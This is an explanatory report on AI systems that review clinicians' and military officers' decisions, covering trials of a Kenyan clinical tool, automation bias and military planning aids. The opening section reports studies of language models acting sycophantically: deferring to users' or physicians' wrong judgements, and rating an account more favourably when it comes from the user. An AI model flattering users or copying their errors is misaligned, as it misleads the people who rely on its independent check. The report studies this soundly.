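Even when an AI has to read the person's decision, the system can hide whose decision it is. This might help, because in the disputes the models judged the same account differently depending on whether it was the user's. A hospital system could present a plan as an unnamed doctor's, although a model might infer that the user wrote it.

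When Lopez and colleagues told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the physician was not confident in her reasoning, the models regained most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. This was less reliable against the most dangerous recommendations, where GPT-5 did not consistently improve.

In Parikh's results, however, models agreed 27 points more often with a statement ending in "maybe?" than with the same statement ending in "right?". In *SWAY* (2026), Claude Opus's sycophancy score for one type of sentence instead rose from 0.14 to 0.51 as the user sounded more committed. A model may reassure a user who says "maybe" about a job offer, whereas a doctor's doubts about her diagnosis give it a reason to look for alternatives. Since the effect of confidence depends so much on wording and task, a system would do better to use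 one standard wording for every user, tested on its model, than to pass on how confident each person sounds.

### Testing a critic with planted errors

An organisation can test a critic before using it by giving it decisions with known faults. The test needs sound decisions as well as faulty ones, because a critic that objects to everything would catch every planted error. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports the false-alarm rate beside every figure for errors found.

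Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* reports that artificial bugs hid how often the models missed real ones, and recommends using real defects where possible. A hospital could use past misdiagnoses that later tests revealed, as long as the AI didn't see those tests.

To detect sycophancy, the organisation would also need to vary what the AI knows about the person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how a model judges an action or opinion attributed to an unspecified person with how it replies when the same text comes from the user. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels the validity of each user claim before grading the model's response.

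The same approach can estimate *c*, the share of mistakes the AI would avoid on its own but repeats after seeing them. Suppose a doctor gets 100 cases wrong, and an AI critic reaches the right answer in 85 of them without seeing her decisions. When it sees her decisions first, it reaches the right answer in only 60 of those 85 and adopts her mistake in the other 25, so *c* is 25/85, or about 29%. In the running example, copying at this rate would reduce final accuracy from 82.25% to about 79.1% if the AI copied only mistakes.

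## What happens when AI reviews clinicians' decisions?

In field studies in Kenya, clinicians with an AI reviewer wrote plans that independent doctors rated as better, but a large trial found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. There is much less evidence about automation bias. In that trial, clinicians at least partly followed 25 of 42 alerts that experts considered unsafe or inappropriate.

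A review system can reduce errors in clinicians' plans without making patients healthier, since many patients recover whatever treatment they receive. Few studies have measured errors, patients' health and automation bias together.

### How AI Consult reviews a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers treat most patients. A clinical officer has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and handles complaints ranging from sore throats to chest pain. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officers' notes during each visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

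The officer types into a patient record with separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. Each time she finishes one of these fields and moves to another, the software sends the model everything she has entered so far. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
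- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, she can still leave her decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia with unusually small red cells, but whose clinician diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia and suggested tests to find its cause, such as iron deficiency or a chronic disease. The clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, although the final record lists no new tests. The alert corrected an oversight, but the clinician seems to have accepted one of the possible causes without testing for it.

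Penda first considered running the review only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was coming.

AI Consult is therefore a critique system with safety-net alerts, but it doesn't strictly separate the officer's judgement from the AI's. A comment on her notes can influence her diagnosis if it appears before she has chosen one. The model also receives her diagnosis before making its assessment. Physicians' mistakes easily misled GPT-4o in tests by Lopez and colleagues, so it may approve some wrong diagnoses that it would not have made on its own.

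### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues studied what happened when Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background without showing its responses. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The main results come from visits after the first month:

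| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that, by the raters' standards, officers' diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% with the tool, and their treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

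The raters judged care from written records, so better notes could have looked like better care. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 in the other group. Errors in history and examination fell most, and they depend most on what an officer writes down. When an answer is missing from the notes, a rater can't tell whether the officer didn't ask the question or didn't record the answer. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

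OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, and others worked for Penda. Random assignment and raters who didn't know the group assignments make it less likely that these interests produced the result, but an independent test was still important.

In its first month, the tool reduced errors in history and examination by 16.7% and in the choice of tests by 13.8%. Diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4% and treatment errors by 4.3%, and neither drop was statistically significant. Officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told each one how her share of visits with unresolved red alerts compared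 with her colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

This campaign probably explains much of the later improvement in diagnosis and treatment, but it could also encourage automation bias. The target counts an unresolved red alert against the officer even when she was right to reject it, so an officer who wants a good score may find it easiest to comply. One officer complained that the tool kept flagging injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Penda's reviewers judged the red alerts generally sound, so more compliance probably helped on average, but the study did not measure how often officers complied with unsound ones.

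Errors were less common when the last response was green, but still frequent. The raters found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the last response about the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. An officer who stopped checking whenever she saw green would have missed many errors. These figures combine officers who could see the colours with officers who could not, so they don't show whether the green tick caused omission errors.

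The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The extra time alone might have improved the officers' decisions, but among visits of the same length, treatment errors were still less common with AI Consult.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they were satisfied to leave with medicine.

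Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the comparison group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. In each group, one patient died after the AI had produced red alerts. The officer treating the comparison-group patient could not see the alerts. The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died early in the study, when the alerts did not always appear. It is unclear whether the officer saw them.

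### The trial of patients' recovery

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' recovery. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

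The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Physicians who did not know which officers had used the tool judged which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below one means lower odds of treatment failure with AI, although the unadjusted failure rate was higher in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another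 the numbers were 90 and 585.

The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range is from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

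Expert physicians also assessed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). This supports the 2025 finding of better plans in the written records. But the trial found no improvement in most of the decisions it checked. Officers with AI diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, and both groups used antibiotics correctly at similar rates. Neither difference was significant.

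Ratings were better but recovery was similar, possibly because many primary-care patients get well without ideal treatment. Another possible reason is that the records improved more than the care. AsthmaCritic, the earlier Dutch system, had also changed what doctors did but was not shown to benefit patients.

The trial may also have underestimated AI Consult's effect. It began only four days after the 2025 study ended, so if it reassigned many of the same officers, some in the comparison group had already used the tool for months and may have learned from it. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases.

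### How often officers followed bad alerts

The trial's most useful evidence on automation bias comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Across all 1,000, officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The counts in the trial's diagram of these decisions show how adherence varied with the quality of the alert:

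| Experts' judgement of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers at least partly followed 78% of the good alerts and 60% of the bad ones. They could therefore somewhat tell the two apart, with a d′ of about 0.5, close to the 0.4 in the datasets Berger and colleagues examined. But they fully followed good and bad alerts at almost the same rate.

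The 60% is based on only 42 bad alerts, so from chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Officers who partly followed a bad alert may also have followed only its sensible part, so fewer than 25 bad alerts may have led to commission errors. Some officers might also have made the same decision without the alert, and the review had no unaided group for comparison.

Bad alerts did limited damage mainly because they were rare. Officers at least partly followed 712 good alerts and 25 bad ones, a ratio of about 28 to one. If 60% of the alerts had been good and 40% bad, and officers had followed each kind as often as they did in the study, the ratio would have been about two to one. A hospital using a less accurate AI reviewer could not rely on its clinicians to filter out the errors.

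Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in this sample. Officers ignored 206 good alerts, about eight times the number of bad alerts they followed fully or partly. The experts considered the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, and in at least 521 of these the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. But the experts could see the AI's advice when they made these judgements, so it may have influenced them too.

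An earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to call up themselves, shows a similar problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 patient records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the officer's final notes. That share is close to the 60% in the later trial, although some officers may have planned the harmful action before they saw the advice. In 118 records, the officer's first notes contained a risk that the officer had fully removed in the final notes.

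Penda's own team had found no unsafe responses when it checked 100 cases from the early version. Later reviewers found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases, a rate at which the team would have expected to see about eight. The model's responses may have changed between the two reviews, but the difference also suggests that the reviewers used different standards for harm. Estimates of how often clinicians accept harmful advice depend on those standards.

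### Why clinicians override alerts

Doctors often dismiss prescribing software's warnings about doses and drug interactions, many of which don't matter for the patient. AI Consult's designers tried to avoid this alert fatigue by interrupting officers only for serious concerns. When they first tested the tool, it raised so many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories that they made the threshold more lenient. They also fixed a fault where acknowledging one alert triggered another.

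The fault shows that a high override rate can result from the software rather than the clinician's judgement. An officer who sees repeated pop-ups while she is still typing has good reason to close them unread.

In the later trial, officers did not follow 23% of the red alerts in the reviewed sample. Experts considered 206 of the 232 rejected alerts safe and appropriate, so the rejections rarely prevented a harmful action. In the earlier review, officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers all advice and includes visits in which the officer may have had nothing to change.

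Workload and habit also affect whether a clinician can act on an alert. Some Penda officers used to finish their notes after sending patients to collect medicines, so the AI's comments arrived too late. Penda had to teach them to write their notes during the visit. Telling clinicians to pay more attention is not enough on its own, because preventing overrides caused by late comments requires a change in the order of work, and preventing overrides of irrelevant comments requires a more accurate critic.

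### When a physician examines the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more strictly whether AI review improves care. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 community health workers, who had less training than physicians, examined 660 patients. Each worker wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model, and then revised it or left it unchanged.

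A physician then examined the same patient and decided on the actual treatment. Later, the physician compared the health worker's first and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. They could therefore check the AI's influence against the physician's judgement and, for those three conditions, against laboratory results.

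The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. Physicians found at least one error in 64% of the first plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI's comments reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 percentage points, but raised the number of tests that physicians considered unhelpful from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

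The laboratory results were similarly mixed. After reading the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more such tests for urinary infection and anaemia. The revised plans added a net 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, with one positive result in each group. The AI's comments did not significantly improve treatment for any of the three conditions.

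Academic physicians who assessed 59 patients from their records alone found errors in the revised plans 15.8 percentage points less often than in the first ones. The treating physicians found errors only 3.6 points less often for the same patients, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had chosen these patients mainly because the treating physicians saw large risks or large changes in their plans.

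Much of this disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI encouraged health workers to treat it, and the academic physicians valued that treatment more than the treating physicians did. The academic physicians had more training and may have seen the long-term risk more clearly. But the treating physicians had met the patients and may have known that the extra treatment was unlikely to work or was not what the patient needed most. Either way, physicians who rate AI review from records can judge it much more favorably than physicians who know the patients. The reductions in error at Penda were also measured by rating records.

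The Nigerian study also measured how well people chose which comments to accept. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggestion would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's or move it further away. Dividing the suggestions that health workers followed by those they received gives these rates:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
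|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| **All suggestions** | **37%** | **34%** |

The total also includes suggestions about the notes themselves. Overall, health workers could barely distinguish helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones, with a d′ of about 0.1. They did better with prescriptions and advice than with tests. A health worker may know that a drug is wrong for a patient but see an unnecessary test as harmless.

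The physician's plan is not always right, so some suggestions that moved a health worker's plan further from the physician's may have been good. The health workers may also have been more willing to accept suggestions because their plans had no effect on treatment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the person in charge will filter out bad advice, especially since the researchers had trained these health workers to treat the AI's comments as possibly flawed.

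After 95% of visits, the health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care, and they reported an error in only 0.5% of visits. But reporting an error meant writing an explanation, which may have discouraged reports. When they left the study, 56% agreed that the AI's comments contained errors. Hospitals that judge an AI reviewer by the number of complaints could miss most of its mistakes.

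Part of the AI's weakness came from the information it received, because a reviewer that reads only a clinician's notes can't account for a symptom she never asked about. When the researchers gave the model the physician's notes on symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's.

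### Breast screening

Radiologists have worked with computer reviewers for decades. Older computer-aided detection software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram after the radiologist had read it, so she could look at them again before making her final decision. Much like a second opinion, the software should in principle have caught cancers she had overlooked without influencing her first reading.

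Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms did not improve radiologists' accuracy in a large American study of clinical practice. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms that radiologists had read with and without the software. Radiologists who worked both ways detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. They may have made omission errors by taking less care over areas that the software had not marked, but the result could also reflect other differences between the places or times in which they worked.

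False marks were probably another problem. Few of the women screened have cancer, so most marks are false alarms even if the software is fairly accurate. A radiologist may then learn to dismiss marks, including the few she needs to examine.

Germany's PRAIM study, which included more than 460,000 women, tested a newer system that raises alerts more selectively. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes its use by 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each scan. The AI labelled a scan as normal when it was confident in that result, and made no prediction when it was not confident. If it was confident that a scan was suspicious but the radiologist had judged it normal, a safety-net alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

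*Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a medical review that also covers breast screening, summarises the results. Among the 260,739 women whose radiologists had AI support, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, which was 17.6% more than in the comparison group. The comparison rate was therefore about 5.7, a difference of about one cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group also called back a smaller share of women for further tests, so they did not find the extra cancers simply by flagging more scans.

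These results are stronger than those for the older software, and they concern something that matters directly to patients. But the study was not randomized, and finding more cancers does not by itself show that fewer women died. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms.

The detection rate also doesn't measure automation bias. It combines the effects of the safety-net alerts and the "normal" labels, which could influence a radiologist before she examined the scan, much as the wrong suggestions did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The alerts might have corrected many missed cancers while the labels caused radiologists to miss a smaller number of others. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare how often radiologists missed cancers after seeing a "normal" label with how often they missed them on similar scans without one.

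### Revised answers about chest pain

AI review could also affect how fairly clinicians treat different patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. Each physician answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, saw GPT-4's response to each, and could then change the answer.

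Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who had seen the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who had seen the Black woman. Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, so the AI left the gap between them nearly unchanged. The physicians did not know that the researchers were studying bias, but each saw only one patient, so the difference in first answers may reflect differences between the physicians as well as between the patients.

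As in the trial by Everett and colleagues, each physician's first answers served as the comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time. The experiment covered a single case and included no deliberately wrong advice. It shows that physicians will change their minds and that good advice can help patients from both groups, but it doesn't measure automation bias.

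ChatGPT's advice on the first question later changed. The correct answer was to give the patient a full dose of aspirin and refer them to the emergency department. Only 12% of physicians chose it at first, while 62% chose low-dose aspirin and an urgent stress test within two to three days. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the same stress test when the researchers repeated the question. That version could have confirmed a physician's mistake instead of prompting her to reconsider. Hospitals therefore need to repeat their tests when the model changes, even if clinicians continue to use it in the same way.

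### Learning and loss of skill

Clinicians may learn from regular criticism and come to need less of it. In the 2025 Penda study, the share of visits where any part of the record got a red first response from the AI fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult. It stayed between 45% and 50% among officers who could not see the responses. For treatment decisions alone, the fall was about 10 to 15 percentage points.

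Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, because these first responses came before the officer had received any comment on that part of the record. It also occurred for history-taking, so better information earlier in the visit can't fully explain the better treatment decisions. But officers may partly have learned what to write in the notes to avoid alerts. For example, a missing vital sign triggered a red alert, so an officer could prevent one by recording the patient's temperature. That is a much bigger improvement if she had not been measuring it than if she had been measuring it without writing it down.

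The officers had the tool throughout the study, so the figures don't show what they would do without it. A clinician can make fewer mistakes with AI and still lose the habit of looking for them without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern in their trial report and cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In that study, after clinics began using AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it than before.

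The colonoscopy software marked possible growths while the doctor was looking, so it did part of the search. AI Consult responds to what an officer has already written, which leaves more of the work to the officer. That is a reason to hope that critique preserves skill better, as the antibody experiments with technologists also suggested. But the colonoscopy study was observational, and no one has directly compared how the two kinds of AI help affect skill.

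Penda's software could support such a test because it can record its responses without showing them. Researchers could hide the alerts from a randomly chosen group of experienced users for a few weeks while the other users continued to see them. If the officers without alerts still made fewer errors than officers who had never had the tool, they would have learned something lasting. If they made more errors than officers who had never had it, the reviews would have made them dependent on a second check.

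## What is known about AI review of military decisions?

Researchers have tested AI systems that propose answers to military problems, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence about AI that criticises a plan officers have already made. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of a similar age. In a smaller experiment, people with military experience first listed the enemy's options themselves, but still left out what was missing from a computer's list.

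### Proposing a plan and reviewing one

Suppose an army brigade must cross a river by dawn. It could use a road bridge in the south, a ford in the north, or a floating bridge that its engineers would build between them.

A system that proposes plans might use satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio messages to rank the three sites, with the southern bridge first. The staff (the officers who prepare plans for the commander) are getting advice first if they see this ranking before they study the problem, and a second opinion if they see it after choosing a site.

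An AI system that reviews plans starts from what the staff have decided. Suppose they chose the southern bridge because it can carry tanks and they believe the enemy's reserve is two hours away. The AI flags drone footage from that morning that appears to show armoured vehicles 40 minutes from the bridge. The staff can send another drone to check. If the vehicles are inflatable decoys, the criticism is wrong, and staff who accepted it without checking might give up a good plan.

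Armed forces already use AI to propose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. American forces reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran. Earlier, 20 people in one Army corps had used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A team that small can examine far less of the original imagery for itself.

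In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets or plans. They think policymakers have neglected these systems because a human still makes the formal decision.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on military advice, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

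The researchers also measured each person's background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it more appropriately.

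These percentages can't establish that conclusion because they combine right and wrong advice. They also include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so the switch rates when it disagreed must have been higher. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that followed AI advice corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

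The task also made it hard to show good judgement. The advice was designed to be right only half the time, which is chance level when there are two possible answers. Participants had correctly identified an average of 53% of the practice aircraft, so many had little skill of their own to rely on.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who will become Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

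This difference is large, and the researchers suspect that military education helps explain it, though they accept that they can't prove this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusted for this and for background in AI, but not for every other difference between the groups. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken part in 2022, before many people had much experience with AI.

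The study doesn't show whether the cadets were better at recognising wrong advice or just less willing to change their answers. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They describe this comparison as limited to disagreements, but it seems to also count people as rejecting correct advice when they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The analysis includes 1,592 of the civilians' easier rounds, which is close to the total of about 1,560 in which they should have received AI advice.

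Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Cadets also lack the experience of serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers.

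### A planning aid that left out options

Identifying an aircraft takes seconds and has one right answer, whereas a staff planning a battle has to consider many things the enemy might do. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested a program of the same name that helps by listing every arrangement of enemy units that fits the staff's assumptions about the enemy's position, forces and habits.

Eighteen people with between one and 21 years of experience in the US armed forces each worked on three scenarios, using a different procedure for each one:

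- They made their own list, then chose between it and Weasel's list.
- They made their own list, then saw Weasel's and could revise theirs.
- They saw Weasel's list before making their own.

Two evaluators with Army experience scored the lists from 1 to 10, and scores were higher on average with Weasel's help. Scores clearly improved for the 13 less experienced participants but did not change significantly for the five with at least six years of experience.

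In one scenario, Weasel's list omitted the arrangements in which the enemy defended every route. Average scores did not fall, but five people who had seen the list also omitted these arrangements, including three of the five most experienced. (One passage of the paper gives the number who repeated the mistake as three, not five.) Only one person had omitted them when working alone.

Four of the five had made their own lists before they saw Weasel's. If these figures are right, at least three of the four gave up options they had already written down. The flight-planning experiments had suggested that people who explore a problem first are less affected by a poor suggestion, but Hayes and colleagues did not find this. Their results also don't show that working first made things worse. Two of the three procedures began that way, so we would expect most of the errors to come from people who had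 worked first, even if working first had no effect.

One of those procedures also made people accept or reject Weasel's list as a whole, so someone who preferred most of it had to accept the gap too. A critique of the person's own list could avoid this problem by suggesting one addition at a time.

### A language-model assistant under pressure

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant built on OpenAI's language models. In the simulation, participants protected a secure site by sending a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to investigate and deal with threats. The assistant suggested the next step and answered questions. The ten participants worked for CAE, which developed the assistant, and none had military experience.

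Each participant worked with and without the assistant, at two levels of demand. The easier sessions had five threats, one after another, and the harder ones had 14, some at the same time.

| Share of threats | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, low demand | 100% | 96% |
| Investigated, high demand | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Resolved, low demand | 80% | 76% |
| Resolved, high demand | 42.1% | 41.4% |

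Only the drop in threats investigated under high demand, about two of the 14, was statistically significant. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and less time watching the site, which probably explains why they investigated fewer threats. The assistant did not help them resolve more threats or respond faster, even though its planning model had received a list of the threats at the start.

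Most suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, who did not measure accuracy. When one participant asked whether more armed units were available, the assistant's answer was yes, although there was only one. The study also did not measure how often people followed wrong suggestions, so it provides no estimate of automation bias. It shows that reading advice can demand too much attention in a fast task, and a written critique would have the same problem.

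The participants were beginners, the task was simple, and newer models might give better suggestions. A planning staff with several hours to work would also have more time to read the suggestions.

### Which command tasks suit a critic

Whether a critiquing program can help depends partly on how much time people have. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) reviews earlier critiquing programs and was written for Canada's defence research agency, which planned to build one for military plans. It concludes that such programs suit tasks structured enough for a program to check whether a plan meets known standards and contains no obvious errors.

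Evaluating and choosing a course of action fits this description fairly well. In the river crossing, a critic could check whether the bridge can bear the weight of the tanks, whether the brigade has enough fuel, and whether two units are scheduled to use the same road at the same time.

Continuous control is harder to review. An officer directing air defences may handle several problems at once without announcing when she finishes one. The program would have to work out which problem each of her actions concerned, and when she had made a decision it could criticise.

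Checks on weight and fuel also depend on physical facts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and direct observations. An AI critic's prediction that a bridge will collapse under a tank can be much more reliable than its prediction that the enemy's reserve will move towards the bridge. If it expresses both objections with equal confidence, the staff may rely too much on the second.

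Irandoust also cites the blood-bank research in support of critics. The report reviews the literature, so it gives reasons to try a critic in military planning but no results from trying one.

### Why results from elsewhere may not apply

Officers may have to act before they can check an AI's criticism, whereas a hospital can often order another test first. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts that there may be no time for human review in missile defence, but argues for protecting it in deliberate strikes. Human intervention can also be dangerous. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that US Navy fighter pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because manual corrections make crashes more likely.

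Officers also seldom learn whether a criticism was right. If the brigade crosses at the ford because the AI objected to the bridge, nobody finds out what would have happened at the bridge. Researchers therefore can't easily calculate separate switch rates for right and wrong criticism, and officers get little practice at telling them apart. Similarly, Weasel's evaluators could judge whether a list of enemy options was good, but they had no real enemy's actions to check it against.

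An enemy may also try to mislead the AI. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese military exercises in which one side lost about half its forces after decoys drew its strikes away from real targets. The details are limited, but the tactic would work against an AI critic too. If the staff and the critic rely on the same drone video, one set of decoys can deceive both, so their agreement provides little reassurance. An enemy who knew that the staff used a critic could also place decoys near the bridge to make it object to a good plan.

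Rank creates a different problem, which the experiments by Hayes and colleagues and Price and colleagues did not capture because participants did not have to defend their decisions to a superior. On a real staff, a captain may hesitate to repeat an AI's objection to a colonel's plan. The colonel may accept a weak objection because ignoring it would look bad if the plan failed. The Kenyan clinics' targets for unresolved alerts created a similar incentive to comply. Talbert argues that career risk and the way armed forces evaluate officers influence behaviour as strongly as software does.

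Personnel can also rely too much on AI because they are following orders, without making any error of judgement themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An AI critic that checks only whether they followed procedure would then approve the resulting mistakes.

### Options the commander never sees

A review of a decision may come too late if another AI system has already removed the best option. Talbert calls this the triage trap. In the river crossing, suppose the system that ranks the sites drops the northern ford because old images show deep water, although the water has since fallen. The staff see only the southern bridge and the floating bridge. Even if they compare these carefully and choose the better one, they would still miss the best site.

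Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give the system's recommendation too much weight. The distinction is less clear under the definitions used for pilots. If the staff have recent images of the ford but don't look at them because the system listed only two sites, they make an omission error. If they have no access to those images, the fault lies with the system or whoever designed the procedure.

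A simple calculation shows how much filtering limits a reviewer:

P(best option chosen) = P(best option shown) × P(best option chosen if shown)

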